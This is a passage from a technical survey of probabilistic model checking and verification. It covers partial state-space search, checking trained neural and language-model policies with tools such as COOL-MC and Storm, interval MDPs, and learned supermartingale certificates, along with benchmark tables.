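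Sometimes a core built for a short period remains useful for much longer. The 100-step core of wlan contains about a tenth of the model's states. Křetínský and Meggendorfer found that the highest probability of leaving it levels off at about 0.017 over longer periods, so under any policy the system stays in the core for 10,000 steps with a probability of at least 0.98. For the version of cyclin with four molecules, they used a 200-step core of 7,769 states to answer a question about 1,000 steps. Building the core and computing the bounds took 3 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for the full model of 431,101 states. Bounds for such longer periods are valid, and the user can see how far apart they are, but the definition of a core does not ensure that they are close together.

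In the airplane model, whether a rare event can be ignored depends on how many flights the plane makes. During a flight, a bit flip occurs with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and triggers a complicated recovery procedure with many states. For a single flight, the program can ignore the recovery procedure, and the core has six states regardless of how large the procedure is. If the plane flies back and forth forever, a bit flip is certain to happen eventually, so the core must include at least part of the recovery procedure. But a simulation that follows the model's probabilities would need about ten billion flights on average to produce a bit flip.

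Convergence is slow even if the simulator goes straight to the recovery procedure. Once it has explored the whole procedure and U is 0 there, each update of the starting state multiplies that state's U by 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, so bringing U from 1 down to 10⁻⁶ takes about 138 billion updates. Value iteration on the full model has the same difficulty. Křetínský and Meggendorfer suggest combining the search with policy iteration, which does not need to approach the result in tiny steps. For a horizon of 100 steps, however, a core of 33 states is enough.

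Rare events also become decisive when the probability being computed is tiny. If a crash has a probability of 10⁻⁹, a search with ε = 10⁻⁶ may stop with bounds of 0 and 10⁻⁶, which is correct but may be too imprecise for a safety case. The relative error of 10⁻⁶ that Budde and colleagues required in the 2020 competition would require bounds about 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so the search could ignore almost nothing. In their 2024 rewrite, Brázdil and colleagues leave special methods for rare events to future work. They mention importance sampling, which simulates unlikely transitions more often than they occur, and importance splitting, which starts extra runs from states closer to the rare event.

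An engineer usually cannot tell from a model's description how many states matter or how large its end components are, so it is practical to run a partial search with a time limit alongside an ordinary model checker. The search's bounds are valid whenever it stops, and they may be good enough long before they reach a fixed precision. Hahn and colleagues note that a tool can stop early if the question is only whether a value is above or below a threshold. To show that the probability of a crash is below 0.01, for example, the search can stop as soon as the upper bound U falls below 0.01, even if the lower bound L is still 0. The 2019 competition left out such questions and compared only numerical results at a fixed precision.

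## Checking one trained policy instead of all policies, 2020 to 2026

BRTDP and the methods that followed it look for the best or worst result over all policies. An engineer who has already trained a neural network to control a robot often needs to know only how likely a crash is if that network makes every decision. The model checker then needs only the Markov chain that the network induces, which may have far fewer states than the MDP.

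### Building the chain from the network

A program can build the induced Markov chain without first building the MDP. It feeds the initial state to the network, takes the action the network outputs, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none remain. A model checker such as Storm then computes the probability of a crash in the chain.

Suppose every state offers four actions with two possible outcomes each. Each step can then continue in eight ways, giving up to 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, paths of ten steps. A fixed policy chooses one action in each state, so only two outcomes are possible at each step and the number of paths falls to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The number of states can fall much less, because many paths lead to the same states and the policy may still reach most of them.

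In the robot example, the program never builds Ledge if the network always goes direct, but it builds all four places if the network always takes the detour.

Apart from the model checker's numerical error, such a result is exact for this policy in this model. It does not cover any other policy, so an engineer who retrains the network has to repeat the check. It also depends on the model being right. Suppose crossing from Ledge really leads to Site with probability 0.6 and to Ditch with probability 0.2, instead of the model's 0.7 and 0.1. The robot that takes the detour then reaches Site with probability 0.75, but the model checker still computes 0.875.

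### How much smaller the chain is

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that trains policies by reinforcement learning and checks them with Storm in this way. The user describes the MDP in PRISM's language. The network can have any size and structure, because the tool uses only its outputs and does not analyse its weights. The table shows some of the paper's results, obtained on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

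| Model | States in MDP | States in chain | Time to build chain | Result for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 s | never runs out of fuel |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 0.3 s | never goes bankrupt |
| James Bond game | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 min | game ends within 15 steps: 0.23 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 min | collides after 471 steps on average |
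| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 min | collides after 546 steps on average |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 min | model checking failed |

The taxi's policy reaches only 3% of the states, and the stock trader's less than 1%. In collision avoidance, where an agent has to dodge two moving obstacles on a grid, fixing the policy removes hardly any states. The chain for the ten-by-ten grid still has 100³ states, one for every way of placing the agent and the two obstacles on 100 squares, presumably because the obstacles keep moving whatever the agent does.

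Fixing the policy still cut the number of transitions from 118.6 million to 29.3 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but checked the resulting Markov chain in about four minutes. Building the chain took much longer than checking it, since the tool has to run the network in every state. On the twelve-by-twelve grid, the tool built a chain with 89 million transitions, but Storm could not check it.

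COOL-MC can also handle uncertainty about what the network will observe. If a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action that the network would choose at any of these levels. This leaves some choices open, so the result is a smaller MDP instead of a Markov chain. Storm then computes the best and worst probabilities over those choices.

### Policies that choose at random

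Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network to output a probability for each action. The 2022 version of COOL-MC simplified such policies by always taking the likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead kept every action with a positive probability. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

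P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

Suppose the robot's network chooses the direct route with probability 0.3 and the detour with probability 0.7. The robot then reaches Site with probability 0.725. A check that considers only the most likely action would give 0.875.

Gross and Spieker compared three calculations on small games. The last column of the table gives the maximum over all policies, computed on the full MDP.

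| Question | Likeliest action only | Policy as trained | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken cross the road? | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: does a collision happen? | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 22 min) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: does a collision happen within 100 steps? | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 22 min) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

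In Crazy Climber, the simplified check gave a collision probability of 0 for a policy that is certain to collide. The climber has unlimited time, so even a rarely chosen action can eventually cause a collision.

The chain for the policy as trained had as many states as the full MDP in all three cases and in a fourth test on Freeway. This is expected because the last layer of such networks usually applies the softmax function, which never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so the policy can reach every state that any policy can reach. Fixing the policy then reduces only the number of transitions, and running the network made the whole calculation up to 3,000 times slower than checking the full MDP. But checking the full MDP cannot determine how likely the trained policy is to fail. For Avoidance, it shows that some policy collides with certainty, while the trained policy collides with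 probability 0.84.

### Language models as policies

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) replaced the trained network with a language model. Their program describes the current state in a prompt to the model and extracts an action from the reply. If it finds no valid action, it can use a default one. The verification result therefore applies to the combination of prompt, language model and extraction rule.

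One test was Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes. The agent starts in one corner and must reach a frisbee in the opposite one. It moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The table shows results for five small open models and a network trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Probability of falling in | States in chain | Time |
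|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 17 | 3 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 14 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 14 | under 1 s |

A policy that moves at random falls into a hole with probability 0.99, so four of the language models did little better than chance. The trained network is about as good as possible, since no policy reaches the frisbee with probability above 14/17, or about 0.82.

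Mistral appears perfectly safe, but its chain has only four states, too few to reach the frisbee, which is six moves from the start. The chain's ten transitions match a policy that always answers "up". Under that policy, the agent keeps pushing against the upper edge of the grid and slides back and forth along the top row forever. A policy can therefore score well on a safety check without making progress on the task, so an engineer should also check the probability of finishing it.

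The running time depends mainly on how long the language model takes to reply. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed about 15 minutes per state, and its run on the stock market model hit the five-hour limit. With Llama, building a stock market chain of 691 states took 11 minutes, and the probability of bankruptcy was 0.15.

Gross and colleagues also had to restrict the language models in two ways. They fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same reply, whereas in normal use the reply may vary. They also included only the current state in the prompt, so the model cannot use earlier steps and the results do not carry over to an agent that keeps a record of its conversation.

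### A policy for treating sepsis

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the tool to an MDP that other researchers had estimated from about 17,000 intensive care records. The MDP has 717 states, nearly all of which represent groups of patients in a similar condition. Its 25 actions combine five doses of intravenous fluid with five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Storm could analyse this model in full. The probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst policy to 0.8751 under the best.

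Gross trained a network to imitate the optimal policy that Storm had computed, then trained it further with reinforcement learning while a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The resulting policy also achieves 0.8751. Its chain still has all 717 states, but it has 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821.

Gross learned more from the check by combining it with tests of what the network bases its decisions on. The network receives 47 measurements for each state. Gross removed one at a time and recomputed the probability of survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered that probability the most, and in a second test this input ranked as the most important in 93.4% of the states. The network may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This can't be detected from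 the survival probability alone, because it is already the highest possible in the model.

This demonstration used a model that did not need the method, since Storm had found an optimal policy before training began. The result also depends on the accuracy of the transition probabilities, which were estimated from treatment between 2001 and 2012. Gross repeats the warning from the model's creators against using it to guide medical practice.

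### Sampling the chain when it is too large

If the chain does not fit into memory, a program can simulate it instead. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 as deep statistical model checking. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how, in each state of a simulated run, the network supplies the action and the simulator draws the outcome from the MDP. Gros and colleagues tested the method on a simplified Racetrack, where a car has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall.

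Because the network chooses every action, the estimate gives both a lower and an upper bound on the probability under this one policy, with the stated confidence. An error of 0.01 requires 26,492 runs, as calculated earlier. At 100 steps per run, the program runs the network about 2.6 million times. That is close to the number of states in the twelve-by-twelve collision model, but the simulator only has to store the current state of each run.

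The method still needs an executable model, and unlike an exact calculation on the chain, it will probably miss very rare crashes.

### Continuous states

A car's speed and position can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot list every state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) groups the states into regions. For each region, it computes the lowest and highest probability that the network picks each action in any state there. The result is an interval MDP, in which every transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

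The program starts with a region that contains all possible initial states. It splits this region until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen amount, such as 0.33, within any part. To find how much the probabilities vary, it encodes the network as an optimisation problem and computes the lowest and highest score the network can give each action. It calculates an action's highest probability from the highest score for that action and the lowest scores for the others. The program then uses the equations of motion to find a region that contains every state the action can lead to, and repeats the procedure for a fixed number of steps.

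An extension of PRISM then computes the highest probability of failure that these ranges allow. This is a valid upper bound because the policy's true probabilities lie within the ranges. The paper's formula for the highest probability of an action subtracts the other actions' lowest scores from 1, which can give an invalid bound and is presumably a misprint. The proof also wrongly uses the upper ends of all the ranges at once, which usually add up to more than 1. It works if one uses the policy's true probabilities instead.

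The bound can be far too high, because the calculation uses the worst value in a region at every step. Suppose a car brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 everywhere in a region and crashes whenever it fails to brake. Over seven steps, the bound on the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52. If the car brakes with probability 0.95 at every step, the true probability is 1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.30.

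Bacci and Parker tested a cruise control policy that follows a car driving at 28 metres per second. The initial gap is between 3 and 10 metres, and the policy's car starts at 26 to 32 metres per second. The table shows upper bounds on the probability of a collision within seven steps. The third column shows whether the program saved time by merging regions that lie inside earlier ones.

| Shape of regions | Allowed variation | Merging | Upper bound | Time |
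|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Octagons | 0.5 | no | 0.12 | 52 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 min |

All five bounds concern the same policy. An engineer who stopped after the first would know only that the collision probability is at most 0.62. Even the last bound does not show whether a collision is possible, because the method gives no lower bound.

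The program could typically handle at most seven steps within three hours. It managed six for balancing a pendulum and 20 for a bouncing ball, where it proved that one policy never fails during those 20 steps. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons each. The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are correct and, in these experiments, that all the randomness comes from the policy.

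### Learning the model as well

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) use a program that learns a discrete model of the environment from simulated runs, without needing equations for it. One network assigns each observation to one of finitely many states, and another predicts which of these states comes next. A model checker can then analyse the policy in the learned model. As Bacci and Parker note, the guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC), because the program has to estimate from samples how far the learned model is from the real system.

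Small errors in such a model can add up. If the predicted probability of any set of next states is wrong by at most 0.001 at each step, the probability of a crash within 100 steps can be wrong by up to 0.1. A guarantee for long periods therefore requires either a very accurate model or a discount that gives later steps less weight.

The error estimate also depends on where the data come from. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored state space. It gives the example of a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data don't include the forklifts there. A small average error in the corridor is little evidence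 that the model is accurate on the shortcut, so the original estimate may no longer hold once the robot changes its route.

Bacci and Parker's bound covers every state in a region, including unfamiliar ones, but it requires correct equations. Delgrange and colleagues' bound requires data that represent the states the policy will visit.

### Markov chains from sequence models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With the text so far as the state, the model is a Markov chain, and its output probabilities are the transition probabilities. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) build this chain for a given prompt and check it with PRISM. Unlike the earlier study of language models as policies, this method covers all the replies a model might give when it samples at random.

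The full chain would be enormous, since even 50 possible tokens allow about 10³⁴ sequences of length 20. The program therefore drops every token with a probability below 0.5% and every sequence whose total probability falls below 0.01%, and it stops after 20 tokens. It assigns the dropped probability to special end states, so the calculation still accounts for all of it.

If φ is a property of finished sequences, such as being a valid plan, its true probability satisfies

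P_chain(φ) ≤ P_model(φ) ≤ P_chain(φ) + P(dropped).

The lower bound is calculated as if none of the dropped sequences had the property, and the upper bound as if all of them did. BRTDP treats unexplored states the same way. The upper bound excludes sequences that already break the rules of the format, because no continuation can repair them.

Spieker and colleagues tested eight versions of a small model that plans how to manufacture a part, each trained on a different share of the data. The table shows the average bounds on the probability that the model outputs a complete plan in the correct format.

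| Training data | Plans matching the reference | Lower bound | Upper bound | Average states in chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.991 | 934 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 1.000 | 55 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 1.000 | 16 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 1.000 | 16 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 1.000 | 18 |

The second column shows how often the model gives the expected plan when it always picks the most likely token. The last three versions all score 100%, but the bounds show that they give different amounts of probability to unlikely alternatives. Spieker and colleagues attribute most of this remaining probability to valid plans that are each too unlikely for the program to keep. They may be right, but the bounds do not prove it because the program never checked how those sequences end.

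For the version trained on 1% of the data, the bounds are almost useless. The program can explore the dropped branches with the greatest influence, but five rounds lowered the median dropped probability only from 0.929 to 0.919. When a model spreads its probability over very many sequences, no small set of branches is worth exploring first. Pruning therefore works best on models that put nearly all their probability on a few sequences.

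Spieker and colleagues also checked whether the operations in each plan come in the right order, such as shaping before finishing. For the versions trained on at least 10% of the data, every plan that the program kept was in order. The researchers warn that the dropped plans could still contain mistakes, but by their theorem the probability of such mistakes cannot exceed the total probability of the dropped plans. That total averages 0.026 for the version trained on 70% of the data.

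The second test used a model with 87 million parameters that writes the formulas of molecules, choosing among about 2,700 tokens. Its chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took about eight minutes to build and 43 seconds to check. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the program found no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, the average probability was 0.248 for complete formulas and 0.084 for valid molecules. The program thus found many invalid molecules, but about three quarters of the probability belonged to incomplete formulas, so the true probability of a valid molecule may be much higher than 0.084.

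Longer texts would make the bounds wider. If the program drops 1% of the remaining probability at each token, it retains 82% after 20 tokens, 37% after 100 and almost nothing after 1,000.

### Memory, several agents and uncertain models

COOL-MC assumes that a policy acts on the current state alone. Many policies also use earlier observations, because a single camera image, for instance, does not show how fast an object is moving. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists verifying such policies among the main open problems.

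Memory makes the chain larger because each state must also include the network's memory. Two paths may lead the robot to the same place but leave different memories, and the program must then count them as separate states. With two outcomes per step, there can be 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, states after 30 steps, as many as the paths over ten steps in the earlier example with four actions and no fixed policy. Existing methods either reduce the memory to a finite number of values or compute a region that contains all possible memories. Marzari and colleagues point out that such a region may also include memories that no real run could produce, which can cause false alarms. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pose a similar problem because they take in a history of varying length.

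Systems with several agents are also difficult to verify, because the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. One can check each agent separately, but Marzari and colleagues consider it an open question when this is enough to show that the whole team is safe. They also list rare failures over long periods and environments that differ from the model as open problems. If the environment may differ from the model, a guarantee would have to cover a set of possible environments, and it is unclear how to compute one efficiently.

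The most mature tools avoid these difficulties by checking a simpler property, whether the network can choose a forbidden action anywhere in a given region of inputs. They need no model of the environment, but a policy can pass this test at every step and still crash because small errors accumulate. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for verifying behavior over whole runs, so the existing tools are hard to compare.

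## Learned certificates that a separate check can confirm

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the numbers meet certain conditions, they are proven bounds on the probability of reaching the target, whether a person, a numerical algorithm or a neural network guessed them. A wrong guess does not meet the conditions, so it fails the check.

### The condition for an upper bound

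A function u gives an upper bound if it meets three conditions:

- u(s) is at least 0 in every state;
- u(s) is at least 1 in every target state;
- in every other state, u(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · u(s′) for every action a.

Then u(s) is at least the value V(s) in every state. The proof compares u with value iteration from below, which starts with 1 for the target and 0 everywhere else. These starting values are no higher than u. If the values are no higher than u before a step, the averages computed in that step are no higher than the averages of u, which are no higher than u by the third condition. So value iteration never rises above u, and neither does its limit, V.

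For the robot with two routes, the numbers 0.9 and 0.88 passed this test after one calculation per state. A formula can pass it for all states at once. Suppose a counter stops when it reaches 0 or N. One action raises it by 1 with probability 0.4 and lowers it by 1 with probability 0.6. Another action does the same with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. To bound the probability of reaching N, take

u(x) = 1.5^(x−N).

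The function u is 1 at N and positive everywhere else. A step up multiplies u by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5, so on average the first action multiplies u by 0.4 · 1.5 + 0.6/1.5 = 1.0 and the second by 0.3 · 1.5 + 0.7/1.5 ≈ 0.917. Neither factor exceeds 1, so u passes the check in every state and for every N. If the counter starts at 10 and N is 50, the probability of reaching N under any policy is at most 1.5⁻⁴⁰, or 9.0 × 10⁻⁸. The exact maximum is 8.9 × 10⁻⁸. If N is a billion, the proof is the same two calculations, while value iteration would have to store a billion numbers.

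A learner might choose a base other than 1.5. With 1.6, the first action's factor is 1.015 and the function fails the check. With 1.4, the factor is 0.989 and the function passes, but the bound is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 16 times as high as with 1.5. A wrong guess can therefore make the check fail or weaken the bound, but it can't produce a false bound.

### Why lower bounds need proof of progress

Reversing the third condition does not give a lower bound, as the example of the robot that can wait at Start showed. For a lower bound on the maximum probability, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a count of steps to the target, using only actions consistent with the claimed numbers. For a lower bound on the minimum probability, the count must allow for every action, since the policy may choose actions that avoid the target.

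An upper bound on the crash probability is enough to show that a crash is unlikely, without such a count, but showing that a robot will probably finish its task requires evidence of progress.

### Guessing numbers for a finite model

Optimistic value iteration applies the upper-bound test to a guess that takes almost no computation to make. Hartmanns and Kaminski run ordinary value iteration until the numbers hardly change, then add the desired precision to each and test the result. For the robot, five steps give 0.848 at Start and 0.864 at Ledge. With a precision of 0.05, the guesses are 0.898 and 0.914. Updating Ledge first lowers its number to 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.898 = 0.8796, and Start then falls to 0.8 · 0.8796 + 0.2 · 0.898 = 0.883. Both numbers fell, so they are upper bounds, and the value of Start is between 0.848 and 0.883. If the program had added only 0.01, its guess for Start would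 have been below the true value of 0.875. Both numbers would soon have risen, and the program would have improved its lower bounds before guessing again.

On 94 benchmark problems, this usually added less than 50% to the running time of plain value iteration and seldom more than doubled it. Plain value iteration gave a wrong result on many of the problems with a larger overhead. But a correct upper bound can fail the test. For the robot, 0.88 at Start and 1 at Ledge are both valid, but the update raises Start to 0.976. The algorithm could in principle keep making such guesses forever. Hartmanns and Kaminski know of this happening only in constructed examples, and their program finished on every benchmark they tried.

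Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025), in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, guess the value of a single state instead. They treat that state as a target worth the guessed amount, solve the rest of the model, and apply the Bellman equation once to the guessed state. If the result is higher than the guess, the true value is also higher than the guess, and likewise for lower. If the guess for Ledge is 0.9, Start is also worth 0.9, and the equation gives 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.88 for Ledge, so 0.9 is too high. A guess of 0.85 gives 0.87, so 0.85 is too low. Each further guess can halve the remaining interval. This test requires the Bellman equation to have only one solution, so the program first merges end components.

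Guessing the values of some states helps because information no longer has to travel through the whole model. For a Markov chain with n states, a fast graph search can find a set of at most 9√n states to guess so that every other state is within √n steps of a guessed state, the target or a dead end. The number of updates is then exponential in roughly √n, while earlier versions of value iteration can need a number exponential in n. It is not known whether an equally fast way to choose the states exists for MDPs.

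The measured gains are much smaller than this theory might suggest. Of 474 benchmark problems, every algorithm solved 170 in less than 0.1 seconds, and the fastest and slowest algorithms were within 10% of each other on another 135. Of the remaining 169, the guessing method was fastest on 86 and another method was faster on 83. On the problems where the guessing method was fastest, the other methods took between 1.28 and 2.71 times as long on average. The comparison left out 162 problems on which at least one algorithm failed, and every algorithm failed on nearly all of these.

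Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues designed fixed point certificates to make results trustworthy. Storm computes the numbers, and a small separate program, which they proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle, checks them in exact arithmetic. These checks exposed bugs in Storm's new code during development. Rounding was a bigger obstacle, because interval iteration with ordinary floating-point numbers often produced certificates that narrowly failed the exact test. More passed when Storm rounded each bound in the safe direction and moved it only part of the way to its new value at each step.

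Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 problems with at least one of two algorithms. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an uncertified exact calculation, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as uncertified interval iteration. Running the verified checker then roughly doubled the total time. The checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for a model with up to a million states. Above ten million states, Storm usually hit the 15-minute limit before producing a certificate.

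None of these three methods uses machine learning. They make results more reliable or faster to compute, but they all store and check a number for every state, so they do not avoid state-space explosion. Avoiding it requires a formula, as in the counter example.

One way to find a formula is to fix its form and let a solver work out the coefficients. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) does this with polynomials for systems whose probabilities are not fully known. The method treats each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, so one certificate covers a whole range of parameters. In the counter example, if the chance of a step up is some unknown p of at most 0.4, the factor for 1.5^(x−N) is still at most 1, so the same certificate works for every such p. The method also produces a policy as a formula in the parameters. Mallik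 and Žikelić tested it on random walks over a continuous range of positions, where the states cannot be listed. A low-degree polynomial can be too simple for a complicated system, which is the main reason for using a neural network instead.

### Training a neural certificate

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The function u of the counter is one under any policy. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network V to be a supermartingale for a robot or other machine with continuous states and one fixed neural policy. They want to prove that it reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region first, with probability at least ρ. V must be positive and meet these conditions:

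- V is at most 1 in every initial state;
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state;
- outside the goal, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value falls by at least some ε > 0 per step.

With ρ = 0.9, V starts at 1 or less and must rise to at least 10 for the system to become unsafe. A positive quantity that does not rise on average grows tenfold with probability at most 0.1. This is the same upper-bound condition applied to (1 − ρ) · V, which is at least 1 in unsafe states and at most 1 − ρ at the start. V cannot keep falling by ε on average without becoming negative, so the system is certain to reach either the goal or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − ρ). The probability of reaching such a state is at most 1 − ρ.

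The training loss measures how badly the network violates these conditions at sampled points. A typical loss is the sum of

- max(0, V(x) − 1) for initial states x,
- max(0, 1/(1 − ρ) − V(x)) for unsafe states x, and
- max(0, average of V(x′) − V(x) + ε) for other states x, where x′ ranges over simulated next states.

A loss of zero does not prove that the certificate is valid, because the loss covers only the sampled points. A verifier therefore checks the whole state space. It adds any point it finds that violates a condition to the training data as a counterexample, and the learner adjusts the certificate and usually the policy too. The loop ends when the verifier accepts the certificate. If it never does, the policy may be unsafe, but the network may also have failed to learn a certificate that exists, or the verifier may be too imprecise to accept a correct one.

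### Where the exhaustive work goes

To check infinitely many states, Badings and colleagues divide the space into cells and evaluate the third condition at the centre of each. They extend the result to the rest of the cell with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If L_V, L_f and L_π are the constants of the certificate, the equations of motion and the policy, then the expected next value of V changes by at most K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) per unit of distance. At the centre x of a cell of size τ, the verifier requires

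expected next value of V < lowest V in the cell − τK.

The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose each variable ranges from 0 to 1, the expected decrease is 0.1 everywhere and K is 10. Then τ must be below 0.01. Badings and colleagues use cells with sides of 2τ/d for d variables, so the check needs at least 10,000 cells for two variables, 3.4 million for three and 1.6 billion for four. The certificate may be a small network, but the check still has to cover every cell, just as value iteration covers every state.

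Proving a higher probability ρ requires smaller cells. If the initial and unsafe states are a distance of 1 apart, V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant L_V must be at least 9 for ρ = 0.9 and at least 999,999 for ρ = 0.999999. Badings and colleagues reduce the required constant by training the network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise by only 2.3 in the first case and 13.8 in the second. This makes the condition on the expected decrease somewhat harder to meet. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants and split cells only where a finer grid could help. With these changes, they could consistently prove probabilities as high as 99.9999%, orders of magnitude closer to certainty than earlier methods.

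A solver can check a certificate without a grid by analyzing the network's formula directly. In a common type of network, each neuron is either off or passes on its input, so 128 neurons allow up to 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, combinations of these states. Solvers rule out most of them in groups, but the problem is NP-hard and may require checking exponentially many cases. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

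*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds the certificate's conditions into training, for systems that move in continuous time under random disturbances. An earlier approach by Neustroev and colleagues (2025) used a loss that only discourages violations, then divided up the state space to check the result. The new algorithm trained both controllers and certificates for several systems. In one, a pendulum with two state variables and a weak motor has to swing up without spinning too fast or going all the way round. Another is chaotic even without the disturbances. Each certificate proved that the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 0.95, the threshold set in advance. Every simulated run succeeded, so the true probability may be well above 0.95, but the simulations do not prove this.

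These results are for systems with few variables and known equations. Delgrange notes that existing methods of this kind need an accurate model, need known and differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. A uniform grid cannot handle problems with dozens of variables, which are common in robotics.

### Reusing what reinforcement learning computes

Reinforcement learning already trains a function on states, called the value function, which differs from the value V defined earlier. It estimates the total reward a policy will collect, with rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 at each step. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward and bounded expected waiting times, this function contains a certificate for anything the policy achieves with probability 1.

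Suppose a robot reaches its goal with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Once at the goal, it stays there and earns 1 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value function is 10 at the goal and 8.18 before it. Subtracting these values from 10 gives a new function that is 0 at the goal and 1.82 before it. Before the goal, the new function falls in expectation from 1.82 to 0.91 in one step, which certifies that the robot eventually arrives. The theorem also covers continuous states and repeated goals, such as visiting a charging station again and again.

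Abate and colleagues tested this on a finite grid world, where they computed the value functions by solving the Bellman equations and confirmed the probabilities with PRISM. The experiment therefore does not show whether a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would be accurate enough. Such a network would have to be very accurate far from the goal. With γ = 0.99 and an expected 1,000 steps to go, the theorem guarantees a decrease of only 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, and a learning error of half that size could cancel it.

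### Certificates for unknown MDPs

All these checks use the transition probabilities. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies programs that can only sample the system under a fixed policy. The certificate is a function that falls by at least some ε on average in every state outside the target, which proves that the policy reaches the target with probability 1. Without further knowledge, no program is guaranteed to find or check such a certificate within a number of samples that depends only on the model's size and the required confidence. This is because, as with the coin that has only landed tails, the one transition that leads to the target may be too rare to have appeared yet.

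The task becomes possible if the program is given a lower limit p_min on the non-zero probabilities. The program estimates the transition probabilities and computes the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model, where this number falls by exactly 1 per step on average. If the estimated probabilities are wrong by a total of η and the largest expected number of steps is B, the number still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average in the real system, so the certificate is valid if Bη is below 1.

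Akshay and colleagues state that they do not claim efficiency. Let D be the number of steps on the shortest path to the target from the state furthest away. The program needs an accuracy of (p_min/2)^D / (2D). For p_min = 0.1 and D = 10, this is 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁵, and by Hoeffding's inequality, estimating even one probability that precisely would take about 8 × 10²⁸ samples. The program is also not given D, and may have to use a value almost as large as the number of states.

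In the experiments, a certificate was computed on one model and then tested on the same model with slightly changed probabilities. The table shows four of the seven cases.

| Model | Error η | Longest expected time B | Guaranteed decrease 1 − Bη | Actual smallest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
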